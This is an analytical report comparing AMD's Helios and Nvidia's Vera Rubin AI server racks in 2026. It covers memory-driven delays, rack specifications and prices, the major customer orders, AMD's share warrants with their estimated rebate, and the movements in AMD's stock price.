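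Other analysts expected memory to delay Rubin. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) dates Nvidia's demand for faster memory to the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce expected mass production of HBM4 to start no earlier than the end of March 2026. It said Nvidia had also adjusted Rubin's timetable because Blackwell was selling so well.

On 25 February, Chu and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the memory makers were still struggling, and expected the first Rubin chips to reach about 20 terabytes per second instead of the promised 22. In March, Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short* relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that the memory shortage had reduced Rubin production plans.

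Nvidia had taken this risk to catch up with AMD. According to Chu and colleagues, it had first advertised a memory speed of 13 terabytes per second, then raised the figure to match AMD's new chip. By July, Shan and colleagues reported that the problems were over. They thought the risk had paid off because Nvidia had nearly closed the gap in memory speed and would still be first to serve tokens at scale. AMD's design had therefore probably slowed Nvidia, though nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

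鲍's *媒体实探英伟达Rubin*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says that dozens of companies had received small numbers of Rubin test racks by 22 July. If some of those racks arrived in June, the rumour Evercore passed on was right about test units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia made its first revenue shipments of complete racks in August. That was roughly the original schedule. The server maker Supermicro had started shipping its own Rubin racks by late September, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

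AMD planned its first Helios shipments for the end of September, so Nvidia's lead in first shipments was only one or two months. Its lead in volume was much larger. On 1 December, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). AMD probably shipped enough chips to fill 300 to 1,000 racks in the whole fourth quarter. Vera Rubin also brought in more revenue in its first quarter on sale than all of AMD did in the third quarter.

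Much of this lead came from Nvidia's experience with its previous racks, whose mistakes it was correcting while AMD built its first rack-scale system. Jensen Huang said in January that removing the cables had cut the assembly time of a compute tray from two hours to five minutes. Nvidia senior vice president Andrew Bell told The Information that Blackwell had caused trouble in hardware, software, diagnostics and manufacturing, and that Rubin was going more smoothly.

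On AMD's schedule, then, Helios would reach volume about one quarter after Rubin. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, it would be two or three quarters behind.

### How the two racks compare

The published specifications are close enough for the two racks to compete for the same customers.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per chip | 432 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
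| Memory bandwidth per chip | 23.3 terabytes per second | 22 terabytes per second (target) |
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 1.8 terabytes per second | 1.8 terabytes per second |
| Reported price per rack | $5 million to $5.5 million | $7 million to $8 million |

Helios has 50% more memory, which helps with very large models and long conversations. AMD also appears to have been charging considerably less, though the prices come from different reports and may not cover the same equipment.

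Gil Luria of DA Davidson thought such comparisons overlooked what customers care about. Roshan reports his view that AMD's products look "great on paper" but that customers want performance across tens of thousands of chips. That depends on networking and integration, where Luria thought AMD had no serious answer to Nvidia. If he was right, AMD needed to get working racks to customers early, because specifications alone would not persuade them.

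### The orders that depended on Helios

Large buyers plan several generations ahead, so a missed date can damage later sales too. Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, recalls an industry saying that customers buy roadmaps, not products. AMD lost much of its credibility when it withdrew from data centres about 15 years earlier, and Morgan thought the company took a decade to regain it. By late July 2026, he considered its roadmaps "absolutely trustworthy", so the February dispute had evidently not changed his mind.

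| Customer | Size of the order | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six gigawatts over several generations | Second half of 2026 |
| Oracle | 50,000 chips at first | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Up to six gigawatts over several generations | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to two gigawatts | First half of 2027 |
| Microsoft | AMD named it as a customer without giving a size | First racks running by November 2026 |

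All five had their first racks running by early November, but one gigawatt is about 4,100 racks, so a few racks are a tiny part of these orders.

Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute strategy, gave a more precise schedule in July. He said the company expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" starting towards the end of the year and to accelerate throughout 2027, according to The Straits Times. That start was still within the half-year AMD had promised, but so late in it that a delay of even one quarter would have broken the promise.

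Anthropic had much less to lose from a delay. It agreed in July to start taking delivery of its chips in the first half of 2027, which fits even the date SemiAnalysis had given for the production ramp. AMD also agreed to help finance this customer by investing up to $5 billion in it.

Microsoft was returning to AMD as a customer. Shan and colleagues say that it dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, then skipped the next two chips. If OpenAI is the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks, as they expect, a delay could have hurt OpenAI through both its own order and the capacity it rented from Microsoft.

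Meta announced its order on 24 February, eight days after SemiAnalysis published its forecast. Negotiations must have begun much earlier, but Meta almost certainly knew about the public dispute over the date when it signed. The order is therefore moderate evidence that Meta believed AMD's schedule or could tolerate some delay. But Meta had protected itself by agreeing a week earlier to buy millions of Nvidia chips, including Rubin.

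Other customers could not count on switching to Nvidia so easily, because Helios is twice as wide as a normal rack and a building designed for it might need changes. But Buck told The Information that when Nvidia allocates its chips, it considers whether customers are physically ready to install servers. A company with power, cooling and an empty hall set aside for Helios would have had a good case for getting Rubin instead, and AMD could have lost the sale for years.

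### How the share warrants work

OpenAI and Meta had a financial reason to be patient. Meta received the same kind of warrant as OpenAI, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Both companies earn the shares in blocks, called tranches, each of which vests only after they have met its conditions.

OpenAI's first tranche vests after AMD has delivered one gigawatt of MI450-series products, according to AMD's filing on the agreement. Further tranches vest as OpenAI buys more, up to six gigawatts. Meta's first tranche similarly vests when AMD has shipped its first gigawatt, according to the AMD filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

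AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the last tranche of each warrant. RTÉ reported that AMD's 1.62 billion shares were worth $267 billion, or about $165 each, when AMD signed with OpenAI. The customers must meet technical and commercial conditions too, which AMD describes in OpenAI's case as the milestones OpenAI needs to reach to deploy the chips at scale. Once all the conditions for a tranche are met, the customer can buy the shares for one cent each and keep or sell them.

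OpenAI can claim the last tranche only after it has bought all six gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600.

According to AMD's filing, OpenAI's first tranche vests only after AMD delivers the whole first gigawatt, although RTÉ wrote that it would vest after the initial shipment in the second half of 2026. AMD could not have delivered a full gigawatt in 2026 on either side's schedule. Even enough chips for 1,000 racks in the fourth quarter would have given OpenAI less than a quarter of it.

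A late first deployment would delay OpenAI's shares but not cancel them, as long as OpenAI met the conditions before the warrant expired. For example, if AMD delivered 400 racks a month from January 2027, it would complete the first gigawatt in early November. If deliveries began in July at the same rate, it would finish in May 2028. A delay might also lower AMD's share price, making the share-price targets harder to reach and the shares worth less. The warrants would then give OpenAI and Meta less reason to keep buying from AMD.

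If both customers earned all their shares under the arrangement, AMD would issue 320 million new ones, reducing its existing shareholders' stake to about 84% of the company. The warrants also reduce AMD's official profit through large non-cash accounting charges, as Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) notes.

#### The estimate of a 105% rebate

Shan and colleagues estimate that the warrants could give OpenAI and Meta a rebate of close to 105%, meaning that each customer's shares could be worth slightly more than everything it had paid AMD for the racks. The estimate assumes that the customer buys enough computing power to earn every share and that AMD's share price reaches $600.

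At that price, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, so a 105% rebate implies that six gigawatts cost about $91 billion. Higher cost estimates give a smaller rebate. The figure in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (Chapman, 2026) would make it 96%. If all six gigawatts were Helios racks at $5 million to $5.5 million each, they would cost $122 billion to $135 billion, and the rebate would be 71% to 78%.

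These calculations are rough because nobody knows what AMD will charge for later generations. Some of each gigawatt may also go to cooling and other equipment, which would mean fewer racks and a larger rebate. But even the lowest figure is a very large discount, and it depends on AMD's share price reaching about three times its late February 2026 level.

A customer also has to wait for the rebate, because it must pay for the racks first and can claim the last shares only after buying its sixth gigawatt, which could take years. If Helios were late, the customer would be short of computing power in the meantime, and future shares would not immediately make up for that.

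### Meta's smaller chip

Meta's order may be less useful to AMD than its size suggests. Shan and colleagues say that most of it is for the reduced MI455X, which has half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, with eight layers per stack instead of twelve. If each layer holds the same amount, Meta's version has about 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the standard chip's and half of Rubin's.

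This makes sense because recommendation systems need more CPUs per accelerator than language models do. Nvidia had made a special version of its GB200 rack for Meta with a similar ratio.

But the smaller chip lacks the large memory that is one of AMD's main advantages. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's infrastructure teams chose it before the company formed TBD Lab, which works on its most advanced language models. They say the lab has no interest in the smaller chip and would much prefer Rubin. They also think few outside customers would want it, so AMD could not easily resell the chips if Meta cut its order. They expect the standard MI455X to be competitive with Rubin, however, and urged AMD to persuade the lab to take that version.

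If this account is right, timing mattered even more at Meta. Rubin was already available in volume while AMD still had to convince the lab to consider Helios. Each month of delay would have given the lab more time to build its work around Nvidia's racks.

Public statements support only part of the claim. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta Just Handed AMD a Deal That Should Terrify Nvidia* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the agreement involves customised GPUs. Su said the products would be "optimised for Meta's workloads", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Inks $100B Chip Deal With AMD*. Neither statement describes the chip as smaller or gives its share of the order.

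### The fall in AMD's shares

Investors reacted twice to reports of a delay. On 30 January, AMD's shares fell more than 6% on the first rumour of a delay, according to Yahoo Finance's *Analysts Remain Bullish on Advanced Micro Devices*. Parameter reported that the shares soon recovered about half the loss.

SemiAnalysis published its more specific forecast on 16 February, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday. The fall of up to 5% on 17 February therefore came in the first trading session after the article.

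Nvidia announced its deal with Meta that evening. Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026) notes that the deal included central processors that compete with AMD's, so it threatened AMD's processor business as well as its AI chip business. AMD's shares fell about 4% in after-hours trading, according to ChatAI's *Meta to Deploy Millions of Nvidia Chips in Expanded AI Deal* (2026).

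Reports that combine the two falls exaggerate the effect of the SemiAnalysis article. FX Leaders' *AMD Stock Slips Below $200 on Chip Production and AI Datacenter Delay* reports a total loss of more than 5% for the day and puts the delay in its headline, although it also mentions a downgrade and worries about growth. The Meta deal better explains the evening fall, but it doesn't explain the fall during the day well unless some investors knew about the deal in advance.

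Even the daytime fall may have had other causes, such as Luria's neutral rating. But his $220 target was above the price at the time, so the rating was a weak reason to sell. Investors had also heard in January about a possible delay, so the article contained less news than it seemed to. Some of them were probably reacting to press accounts of the article.

The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. AMD was still down about 2.5% at midday, which at about $200 a share took roughly $8 billion off its value. A month later, analysts expected the whole MI400 series to bring in $7.2 billion in 2026. Postponing those sales by two quarters should cost shareholders much less than that. Either investors feared that AMD would lose customers for good, or something else was also pushing the price down.

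Meta's order moved the shares further in the opposite direction a week later. AMD closed at $196.60 on 23 February and rose more than 9% before the market opened the next day, when Meta announced the purchase, according to Fintool's *Meta and AMD Strike $100 Billion AI Chip Deal* (2026). The SemiAnalysis forecast probably contributed to the daytime fall on 17 February, but these figures don't show by how much. Comparing AMD with other chip companies hour by hour would give a better estimate, because it would remove the effect of industry-wide movements that day.
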